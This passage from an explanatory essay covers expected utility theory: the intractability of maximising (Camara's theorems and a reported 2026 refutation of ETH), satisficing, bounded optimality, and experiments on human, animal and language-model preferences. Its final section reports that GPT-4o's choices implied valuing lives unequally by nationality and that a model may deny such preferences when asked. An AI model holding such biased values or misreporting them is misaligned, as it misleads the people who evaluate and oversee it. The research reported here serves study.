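| Both | £200 | £0 | 7.07 |
| One | £100 | £17.16 | 7.07 |
| Neither | £0 | £34.32 | 2.93 |

The investor gets 7.07 for every condition met and 2.93 for every condition missed, so the best portfolio also gives the best setting of the switches. (Longer lists of conditions need more decimal places.) Camara proves that a similar conversion exists for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate parts.

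This result also applies to the as-if reading of utility. An investor who always chose the best portfolio by instinct would still be solving MAX 2-SAT, and we could use their choices to solve other hard problems.

But the theorem assumes that the agent must choose well from every possible menu. A program can store the best answer to any single menu, and some families of menus are easy to choose from. For example, suppose the investor can buy any fraction of each asset, and there are few enough possible states of the economy to list. Standard methods then find a portfolio as close to the best as we like in polynomial time, because with a square-root utility, a search that improves the portfolio step by step can't get stuck at one that is better than similar portfolios but not the best overall. Camara recommends that economists check whether maximising is tractable in the model they propose.

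### When only some choices interact

Most utility functions aren't symmetric, because goods such as snow boots and petrol aren't interchangeable. For these functions, Camara draws a graph with a node for each choice. A line joins two nodes if, with all the other choices held fixed, the effect of changing one choice on utility depends on the other.

In one of Camara's examples, a consumer chooses a city to live in and which products to buy. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products, so the graph is a star with the city at its centre. The consumer can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With five cities and 50 yes-or-no purchases, this takes about 500 evaluations instead of 5 × 2⁵⁰. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

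To measure how much the choices interact, we delete nodes from the graph, or merge two joined nodes into one, until every remaining node is joined to every other. The largest number of nodes that can remain is the graph's Hadwiger number. It is 2 for the star, however many products there are, and n if all n choices interact with each other. (Camara gives 1 for the star, which doesn't affect the argument.) A utility function is *Hadwiger separable* if its graph's Hadwiger number grows no faster than a multiple of log n. In a symmetric function either all the choices interact or none do, so it is Hadwiger separable only if it is a sum of separate parts.

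By Theorem 2, an agent can tractably maximise expected utility only if its utility function is Hadwiger separable. The proof relies on a hypothesis, discussed in the next part of this section, about the difficulty of logic problems. Theorem 3 is a partial converse. If a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to calculate for any outcome, then an agent that can combine its choices freely can tractably maximise its expected value. Both theorems allow the agent some "advice", extra information that depends on the length of the menu's description but not on its content.

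Theorem 3 seems too strong. Suppose a planner chooses a use for each plot in a square grid, and each plot interacts with its neighbours. We can draw this graph without lines crossing, and deleting nodes or merging neighbouring ones never forces lines to cross. Five nodes that are all joined to each other can't be drawn that way, so the grid's Hadwiger number is at most 4. Yet Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state of a flat network of magnetic spins in an external field is as hard as MAX 2-SAT, and a sum of utilities from neighbouring plots can encode the spin problem. The converse is safer with treewidth, a stricter measure that stays small for the star but grows with the size of a grid.

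### The trilemma

An agent that can't tractably maximise its real objective can either maximise a simpler utility function or use a method that doesn't maximise any utility function. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that the second option can be much better.

The theorem assumes that some problems in NP remain intractable even with advice of polynomial length, which computer scientists write as NP ⊄ P/poly. For many objectives, including the square root of total income, two things then follow:

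- If an agent's choices are tractable and maximise any continuous utility function, the share of the best payoff that it can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of choices grows.
- A tractable method that fits no continuous utility function always achieves at least half of the best payoff.

The menu in Camara's proof shows how this happens. An investor chooses between two versions of each of 100 assets, and there are 102 equally likely states of the economy. The "spread" version pays 1 in a single state, different for each asset. The "clumped" version pays 1 in the same two states for every asset. An investor who values each asset separately always takes the clumped version, because it pays twice as often. The expected square root of total income is then 2 × √100 / 102, or about 0.20.

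A greedy investor instead goes through the assets in order and makes each choice as if all later assets will pay nothing. This investor still takes the clumped version of the first asset. Taking the clumped version of the second would raise income from 1 to 2 in two states, adding 2 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83 to the sum of the square roots, but the spread version adds 1. The greedy investor therefore takes the spread version of the other 99 assets and gets (2 + 99) / 102, or 0.99, which is the highest possible score. With 10,000 assets, the investor who values them separately gets only 2 per cent of the best payoff.

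The greedy method violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier choices absolute priority over later ones. Camara also describes an agent that tries both methods on each menu and keeps the better result. Its choices violate a basic consistency condition because the utility function it appears to follow changes from menu to menu. Such an agent may be exploitable in some situations, but in this example, an investor who values each asset separately loses 80 per cent of the payoff.

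The triviality construction can't provide a utility function here, because it assigns a separate utility to each whole history, whereas utility in Camara's model can depend only on the incomes.

### What the 2026 refutation changed

Theorem 2 depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Each condition now names three switches, and the question is whether some setting of the switches meets all the conditions. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in time 2^(cn).

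In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI released its result on 26 October (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n), where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". This exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the new algorithms take less time than 2^(cn) once n is large enough.

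Theorem 2 assumes the non-uniform version of the hypothesis, in which 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that receive advice. The new algorithms need no advice, so they refute this version as well. (As Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains, other researchers use "nonuniform" for the original hypothesis, which allows a different algorithm for each c. That one is also false.)

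| Camara's theorem | What it assumes | Position after October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A tractable symmetric utility is a sum of separate parts | P ≠ NP | Keeps its support |
| 2. A tractable utility is Hadwiger separable | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | Loses its support |
| 3. A Hadwiger separable utility is tractable | No hardness hypothesis | Unaffected by the refutation, but doubtful for grids |
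| 4. The trilemma | NP ⊄ P/poly | Keeps its support, with a small repair to the proof |

Nobody has shown that the conclusion of Theorem 2 is false, and a slightly weaker version looks defensible. Camara showed that tractably maximising a utility function with Hadwiger number d would solve MAX 2-SAT with d switches in time polynomial in n. Brunner and colleagues suggest replacing the refuted hypothesis with one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to refute that. If the hypothesis also holds for algorithms with advice, the Hadwiger number of a tractable utility function can't grow as fast as (log n)^1.02, for example. This limit allows only a little more interaction than Camara's original one.

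The printed proof of Theorem 4 needs repair because one line cites Theorem 2 to show that a tractable utility function has few interactions. Camara's Corollary 1 can replace Theorem 2 there. Corollary 1 shows, assuming only NP ⊄ P/poly, that the Hadwiger number can't grow as fast as any fixed power of n. The guaranteed share of the best payoff still falls to zero, though the repaired proof doesn't show that it falls quite as fast.

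Theorem 1 depends on P differing from NP, which is still an open question. Cook noted this in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the day after OpenAI's announcement, and Brunner and colleagues still treated P ≠ NP as an assumption in November. The new running time is far from polynomial. For a million switches, it is about 2 to the power of 970,000, even if we set the unknown constant to 1. But the exponential time hypothesis was also widely believed, so it seems reasonable to be a little less confident in the other hypotheses than before.

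The new algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and conditions). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm but still estimated that it would beat older methods on general 3-SAT problems only beyond about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Results about growth rates can therefore have very little bearing on problems of a particular size. Camara's theorems, likewise, don't show that 50 or even 500 interacting choices are too many for anyone.

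### Evidence from people

In *Uncertainty and Computational Complexity* (2019), Peter Bossaerts, Nitin Yadav and Carsten Murawski argue that maximising subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations, and that this makes Savage's axioms implausible as a description of how people choose.

In the knapsack problem, someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A shopper with a fixed budget faces the same problem if the goods come in whole units. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and there is one 6 kg item worth £13 and two 5 kg items worth £10 each. Someone who picks the item with the best value per kilogram first takes the £13 item and has no room for another, but the two 5 kg items fit together and are worth £20.

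Murawski and Bossaerts tested people on problems like this in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016). They graded each problem's difficulty by how many items a person had to choose correctly before the value-per-kilogram rule would complete the best set. In the example above, that number is one. Only a minority of participants found the best set, and success became rarer as the number rose. Those who found it didn't seem to realise they had.

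These experiments are good evidence that people don't maximise exactly, even when they know every value and weight, but they are weaker evidence for the argument from intractability. The problems had about a dozen items, so a computer could check all of the few thousand possible sets almost instantly. Limits on memory and time probably explain the mistakes better than how quickly the problem gets harder as items are added.

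Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski also argue that collecting random samples and updating probabilities, the usual way of reducing uncertainty, works badly here. The shopper already has all the relevant information and is uncertain only because they haven't worked out the answer. If there are 50 items and one best set, a million random guesses have less than a one in a billion chance of finding it.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

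Herbert Simon proposed a different account of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon's agent sets a standard for what is good enough and searches until it finds an option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises the acceptable price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon later called this *satisficing*.

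Satisficing can take much less work than finding the best option. If one portfolio in a hundred is good enough, a random search takes 100 attempts on average, whether there are a thousand portfolios or 10¹⁵. But this advantage depends on a modest standard, because finding out whether any portfolio reaches a very high target can be as hard as finding the best one. The agent therefore also needs to lower its standard when the search fails.

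Calculating exactly when to stop searching is itself a decision problem, often a harder one than the original. If the agent must also decide how long to work on that calculation, it faces a third problem, and so on. This makes it hard to treat a satisficer as a maximiser that allows for the time and effort of searching, as an economist might.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by using the utility function to evaluate the agent's program from outside. For a given machine and environment, the *bounded-optimal* program is the one with the highest expected utility among all the programs the machine can run. The agent itself needn't calculate any utilities.

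Suppose our courier robot can use either of two route planners. One always finds the shortest route but takes 40 minutes, so the parcel arrives late, for a utility of 0.6. The other takes two seconds and finds a slightly longer route, which gets the parcel there on time, for a utility of 1, in 95 per cent of cases. Its expected utility is 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.6) = 0.98. The second planner is the better program, even though it usually misses the best route. In the same way, the greedy method can be a better program for an investor than one that obeys the axioms.

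This approach still uses a utility function, but the designer maximises it by choosing the agent's program. That choice is hard because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine once problems are complex enough.

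The looser standard makes it possible to build good programs from simpler parts. Suppose a robot doesn't know how long it has to plan. It can run a planner with a one-second limit, then a two-second limit, then four seconds, and so on, keeping the best plan so far. When time runs out, the longest completed run will have had at least a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, that run could do at least as much computation as a planner given the full time on the original machine.

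### Is approximate maximising enough?

A defender of the utility model can accept all this and reply, often with good reason, that capable agents maximise approximately. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best payoff for any objective that has diminishing returns and never falls as the numbers rise, and it often does much better. Murawski and Bossaerts found that participants did better on value in harder problems, even though they found the best set less often.

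But some objectives are hard even to approximate. Suppose a host wants to invite the largest possible group of guests who all get along. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in the 1990s that, if P differs from NP, no tractable method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest group, however small.

Even when an agent's payoff is close to the best, its choices may be hard to predict from its utility function. In the example with 100 assets, the best portfolio contains one clumped asset, but any portfolio with four or fewer comes within 1 per cent of the best payoff, and there are about 4.1 million such portfolios. If we know only that the investor nearly maximises, we can't tell which one they will choose. We could predict the choice better if we knew how the investor searches. The greedy method, for example, always makes the first asset the clumped one.

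## In which settings does the model describe choices well?

Leonard Savage thought that expected utility theory applied only to some decisions, which he called small worlds. In a small world, the agent can list its options, the states of affairs that could matter and the consequences of each option in each state before it chooses. *The Foundations of Statistics* compares this approach to the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasts it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". In a large world, the agent has to leave some questions until they arise because it cannot work through them all in advance.

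Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, sets out Savage's own example of a small world. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. We can add some utilities:

| Option | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (1) | No omelette (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (0.95) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (0.75) |
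| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (0.78) | Five-egg omelette (0.80) |

If the egg has a 90 per cent chance of being good, breaking it into the saucer has an expected utility of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for breaking it into the bowl and about 0.78 for throwing it away. The cook should break the egg straight into the bowl only if the chance is above about 94 per cent.

Few decisions are this tidy. Savage wrote that nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess by looking before leaping in this sense, a passage his son Sam Savage quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

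### Binmore's argument

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that decision theory is valid only in small worlds. Savage's axioms require an agent's judgements to be consistent, but not accurate. Consistency isn't always worth having. For example, physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

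On Binmore's reading of Savage, consistency is valuable because of the work an agent does to achieve it. The agent imagines each piece of information it might receive, considers what it would then believe, and adjusts its gut feelings until those beliefs are consistent.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has a disease and a 40 per cent chance that a test will come back positive. The doctor expects to be 60 per cent confident of the disease after a positive result and 20 per cent confident after a negative one. These judgements conflict, because the weighted average of the last two, (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.2), is 0.36, not 0.30. On reflection, the doctor might decide that a negative result should reduce the chance to 10 per cent, which makes the average 0.30.

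Once the doctor has done this for every possible result, the starting probabilities summarise all that thinking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives the conclusions the doctor has already reached. But in a large world the agent can't consider every possible event in advance. When something happens that it didn't consider, such as the financial crisis of 2007–08 for many economists, it would be foolish to apply the formula without thinking again.

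This seems right as an argument about what justifies the axioms, but we need experiments to find out how often people's choices fit the model, in small worlds or large ones.

### Can a small world stand in for a large one?

Savage dealt with the problem of large worlds by reducing them to smaller ones. The cook's table, for example, ignores whether the eggs are fresh, although a guest might notice. The outcome "six-egg omelette" is therefore a lottery between a fresh omelette and a stale one. If their utilities are 1.1 and 0.9 and they are equally likely, the cook can enter the average, 1, in the table.

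According to Drechsler, Savage considered a small world adequate if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of a "grand world" that includes every detail. The axioms guarantee agreement only for the utilities. The probabilities can differ when an outcome is worth more in one state than in another, which is why the courier robot's choices fitted a confidence of either 0.7 or 0.5. The statistician Glenn Shafer objected that nobody can check whether the probabilities agree without the grand world, which the small one was supposed to replace. The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* explains that the philosopher James Joyce later developed a version of the theory in which an option's expected utility is the same however finely the agent divides the states. Even with this version, the cook must have some idea of how much the omitted details matter.

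A newer version of the reply accepts that the model will be incomplete and has the agent keep revising it. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, starts with a tree of possible decisions and events, and cuts it off where further analysis would be too difficult. At each cut end, the agent enters an estimate of how well things will go from there. After each decision, it does the following:

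1. Drop the branches that can no longer happen.
2. Add detail to those that remain.
3. Take the action with the highest expected utility in the new tree.

Chess programs work in roughly this way. Hammond also describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. Its first model includes the cost of drilling and the effect of more water on local prices. The agency then realises that the deeper well might draw water from under neighbouring villages, so it adds the option of surveying the groundwater before deciding whether to drill.

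The quality of such a decision depends heavily on the estimates used at the points where the model stops looking ahead. A chess program can test its estimates against the results of millions of games, but the village can't test its estimates this way because it digs only one well. Hammond also warns that maximising within a model that leaves out an important possibility can be disastrous. The reply therefore works best where an agent faces similar decisions many times and soon finds out how they went.

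### Four settings

The model should describe choices better when somebody else has listed the agent's options. It also helps if everyone agrees on what counts as an outcome, because then we can't rescue the model by redescribing the outcomes afterwards. If the stakes are stable, a utility function that fits today's choices should also fit tomorrow's. Repeated feedback lets an agent correct its mistakes, and competition can remove agents that don't.

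| Setting | Options and outcomes | Stakes | Feedback | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auctions | Listed in the rules | Stable | Depends on the format | Strong |
| Board games | Listed in the rules | Stable | Frequent | Strong |
| Home insurance | Listed in the policy | Fairly stable | Rare | Between insurers, not customers |
| Animal foraging | Limited by what is in reach | Vary with hunger | Frequent | Strong |

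The model has a clear measured success in auctions, and a failure there that helps explain it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is whatever the item is worth to the bidder, regardless of their attitude to risk. If the item is worth £20 to them, raising their bid from £20 to £25 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between those amounts, and then they pay more than the item is worth to them.

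In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested the model's price predictions in laboratory auctions, telling each bidder what the item was worth to them. When people submitted sealed bids, prices averaged about 11 per cent above the prediction. When the price instead rose on a clock and bidders dropped out one by one, prices soon settled close to the prediction. The best strategy is the same in both formats, but a bidder who stays in after the clock passes the item's value to them can see that winning now means losing money, whereas overbidding in a sealed auction often loses the bidder nothing.

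Board games seem to meet all the conditions, but Savage and Binmore classify them differently. For Savage, chess was already too large. For Binmore, a game is a small world "almost by definition", because its rules determine every possible position. The difference is between what could be listed in principle and what a player can list. Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so those endgames are small worlds in practice, at least for someone with the tables. Earlier in the game, the aim of winning predicts that a strong player won't give away a queen for nothing, but it often doesn't tell us which of several good moves the player will choose. (The limits on computing the best action apply here too.)

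The model describes insurance less well. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Savage tried to explain why the same people both gamble and insure their houses. According to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, they proposed a utility function that gets steeper over small sums of money, which makes small gambles attractive, and flatter over large sums, which makes insurance attractive.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this approach can't explain caution about small sums. Suppose someone always refuses a coin toss that would lose them $10 or win them $11. If the shape of their utility function is the reason, then each time they become $21 richer, the value of an extra dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of what it was. After 100 such steps, when they are $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1/13,000 as much. Rabin also showed that someone who refuses a coin toss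 to lose $100 or win $105 at every level of wealth must also refuse to risk $2,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

People do show this kind of caution when they buy insurance. Justin Sydnor found in 2010 that a typical American homeowner paid about $100 a year to reduce their deductible, the part of a claim they must pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5 per cent of customers made a claim each year, so the reduction was worth less than $25 a year on average. The policy lists the options and outcomes clearly, but a customer who claims once in twenty years gets little feedback about the choice.

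The model predicts well how some foraging animals divide themselves between food sources. In 1982 David Harper described an experiment with 33 ducks on a pond in Cambridge. Two people stood apart and threw pieces of bread, one of them twice as often as the other. If each duck goes where it can expect the most bread, two thirds of them should gather near the faster thrower, because then no duck would gain by moving. The ducks split up in about that proportion within a minute or two. The prediction held only for the flock as a whole, since dominant ducks took more than their share. A simple rule, such as leaving when bread becomes scarce, might also produce the same split, so the experiment is better evidence that ducks act as if they maximise utility than that they do so in their minds.

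### Consistency in ordinary people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested whether ordinary people's choices fit any utility function. The experiment covered 1,182 Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, knowing that each was equally likely to pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed at random from round to round.

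Suppose the participant can have up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones in the first round, or any mixture along the line between them, and chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round the limits are 50 blue or 100 red, and the participant chooses 40 blue and 20 red. Each choice would have used only 80 per cent of the budget in the other round. So in each round the participant could have had the other round's choice plus more tokens of both colours, but turned it down. No utility function that increases with the number of tokens fits both choices.

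The consistency score is the largest share of the budgets that can be kept without such contradictions, so this participant would score 0.8. The average score was about 0.88. To interpret these scores, we need to compare them with those of simulated people who choose at random, because random choices don't score zero.

Choi and colleagues found that men, younger people, and people with higher incomes and more education chose more consistently. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and family structure. This suggests that the experiment measured something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthy.

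The test is weaker than a test of expected utility theory. Someone who put every token in the blue account would get a perfect score, because a function that counts only blue tokens fits their choices. Yet they would sometimes choose a chance of 60 blue tokens over an equal chance of 100 red ones.

### The Allais choices

In Allais's problem, people usually choose a gamble on £1,200 in the first case and a sure £1,000 in the second. These choices violate independence, so no utility function on sums of money fits both. Stefánsson recounts that Savage made the same choices when Allais presented the problem to him, then decided that this was a mistake and changed one of them. Binmore sees this as an example of the adjustment that the theory assumes an agent has already completed.

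The Allais paradox depends on how the experiment is designed. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments and found that the paradox is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. In other designs it can weaken or even reverse. The independence axiom may therefore be a better approximation of choices with modest, real stakes than Allais's original problem implies.

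Daniel Ellsberg devised another well-known problem in 1961, this one about unknown probabilities. An urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite.

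Binmore suggests that the way experimenters present this problem makes it a large world, since participants may suspect that someone has rigged the urn. One study found that asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse to the unknown probabilities. When Binmore and colleagues presented the problem as a small world, they found little aversion. But Binmore adds that expected utility theory fits reasonably well only if researchers also screen out people who fail some other test of rationality, which makes the result less informative about people in general.

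### Do people choose in circles?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences violate transitivity in a predictable way. Tversky used five lotteries, shown here with the prizes in the dollars of 2007:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $28.00 | $26.60 | $25.20 | $23.80 | $22.40 |

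Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning will choose the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, and so prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in the chance of winning between a and e is too large to ignore, so they prefer e to a. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed likely to do this, offered them each pair 20 times, and concluded that five had circular preferences.

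Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. Tversky counted someone as preferring whichever lottery they chose more than half the time. But people's tastes may vary from day to day. One person's choices over three days can add up to a cycle, as the three company directors' votes did, even if the person's preferences are transitive on each day.

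Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If someone chooses a over b on 80 per cent of occasions and b over c on 80 per cent, both preferences must hold together at least 60 per cent of the time. If their preferences are always transitive, they must choose a over c at least that often. By this standard, only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly failed, and another was borderline.

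They then ran their own experiment with 18 people whom they hadn't selected in advance. Each person chose repeatedly from three sets of lotteries, one of which offered prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices showed a significant violation, both from the same person, and chance alone could easily produce that many.

The test could still miss people whose preferences are only slightly circular. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 participants in all. They fitted models in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time, for instance by weighing the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. For about a fifth of participants, the best fit was one of these models that allows circular preferences, and for most of those people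 the evidence against the transitive alternatives was strong. Some of the studies had selected their participants in advance, so the share in the general population is probably lower. Most people's choices seem to be transitive even when an experimenter has designed the options to produce circular preferences.

Animals may do worse on such problems. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 12 grey jays chose between food rewards, and found that four of the birds significantly violated their test. The larger rewards lay further down a tube. This trade-off is unusual for a jay, so natural selection may not have prepared the birds for it.

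### Does market experience help?

Binmore reports general agreement that people in markets often behave as rational theories predict, although expected utility theory predicts individual decisions poorly. A market's success isn't good evidence that the people in it are rational. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders who made random offers, with the only restriction being that they couldn't trade at a loss. The simulated market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

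Experiments on individuals suggest that experience brings choices closer to the model but doesn't remove every violation. In 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker gave students a series of problems like Allais's. The choices of those who saw the result after each decision moved towards expected utility theory, while those who could only think the problems over improved less. In 2005 Michael Haigh and John List found that professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade made the Allais choices less often than students, but some still did.

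List had already studied a related anomaly, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. At a sports-card fair in the United States, List gave people one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. Nearly half of the dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did. People who don't get attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, so List later tested whether experience itself matters by giving randomly chosen people extra practice at trading. This also weakened the effect of ownership.

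Santosh Anagol, Vimal Balasubramaniam and Tarun Ramadorai found in 2018 that the effect can survive in a real market with much higher stakes. When an Indian company's new shares are oversubscribed, a lottery may decide which applicants receive them. Once trading begins, winners can sell their shares and losers can buy some, so the two groups should eventually hold similar amounts. Instead, winners were much more likely to hold the shares, even two years later. The difference was smaller among investors with more experience of such offerings but persisted even among the most experienced.

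## Do large language models behave like utility maximisers?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. Developers then usually train it to act as an assistant. It can answer thousands of questions in a day, so researchers can test its choices far more thoroughly than those of people or animals. When researchers write that a model "prefers" an outcome, they normally mean only that it tends to choose it. In that sense, many models have preferences that fit a utility function well, but the function is often a much poorer guide to how they act.

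### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

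They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of choice in which an outcome's utility varies at random each time it comes up. The utility follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak 0.4 and a parking fine −0.2, all with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot over the kayak 73 per cent of the time, and the kayak over the fine equally often. It should also choose the parrot over the fine 88 per cent of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. In practice, a computer works backwards and searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded answers.

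To test the result, researchers hold back some pairs and check whether the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean. This is a real test because the function is much smaller than the list of choices. For 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs, but the fit uses only 1,000 numbers. By contrast, Shah's function for the twitching robot needed a separate entry for every choice.

### Does coherence grow with capability?

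Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better and circular preferences were rarer. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly selected triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random between each pair.

The fit extended to lotteries. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

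Other evidence suggests that these rankings aren't just noise. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, and three further runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The paper also trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the utilities from the model's internal activity, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about the ranking, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses this information to choose.

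One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings fits less well with a consistent maximiser. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, the more capable ones followed a hyperbolic discount curve more closely. A hyperbolic discounter might, for example, divide each sum by one plus the delay in months. It would prefer $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, which it values at only $750. But it would also prefer $1,500 in 13 months (valued at about $107) to $1,000 in 12 months (about $77). After a year it would reverse this second preference, like the agent in an earlier example that kept putting off work.

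Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stayed consistent when the outcomes changed slightly. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ranked from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might range from a medicine that barely relieves a disease to one that cures it. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per statement. If a model chooses the medicine over a given statement half the time, it should choose a better medicine at least as often. The table shows how often a model's choices passed this test across all seven versions, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

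| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a single drop from 10 choices out of 20 to 9 counts as a failure. But seven different numbers in random order would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing, so the models were clearly responding to the rungs, though with frequent lapses. The test also assumes that more of the good feature is always better, as we assumed about the courier robot's battery charge. Ajayi and colleagues had people review the ladders and kept only those that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order.

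The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which seems to conflict with the earlier trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and did find fewer circular preferences in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 for choices between questions to answer. Some of that trend came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option appeared first. Because the order was random, their choices looked random too and produced many circular preferences. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, and for work tasks it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Very weak models are probably less coherent than strong ones, but we shouldn't expect each new model to be more coherent than the last.

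### One ranking or several?

A model that gives different answers on different occasions might have one ranking with some random noise, or it might switch between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models with publicly available weights. If a model with one ranking and the same amount of noise for every option chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time.

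In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than random error could explain. In one set of dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The Thurstonian model can explain some violations of the rule, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. It can't explain this cycle, because it always makes the outcome with the higher mean utility the more likely choice.

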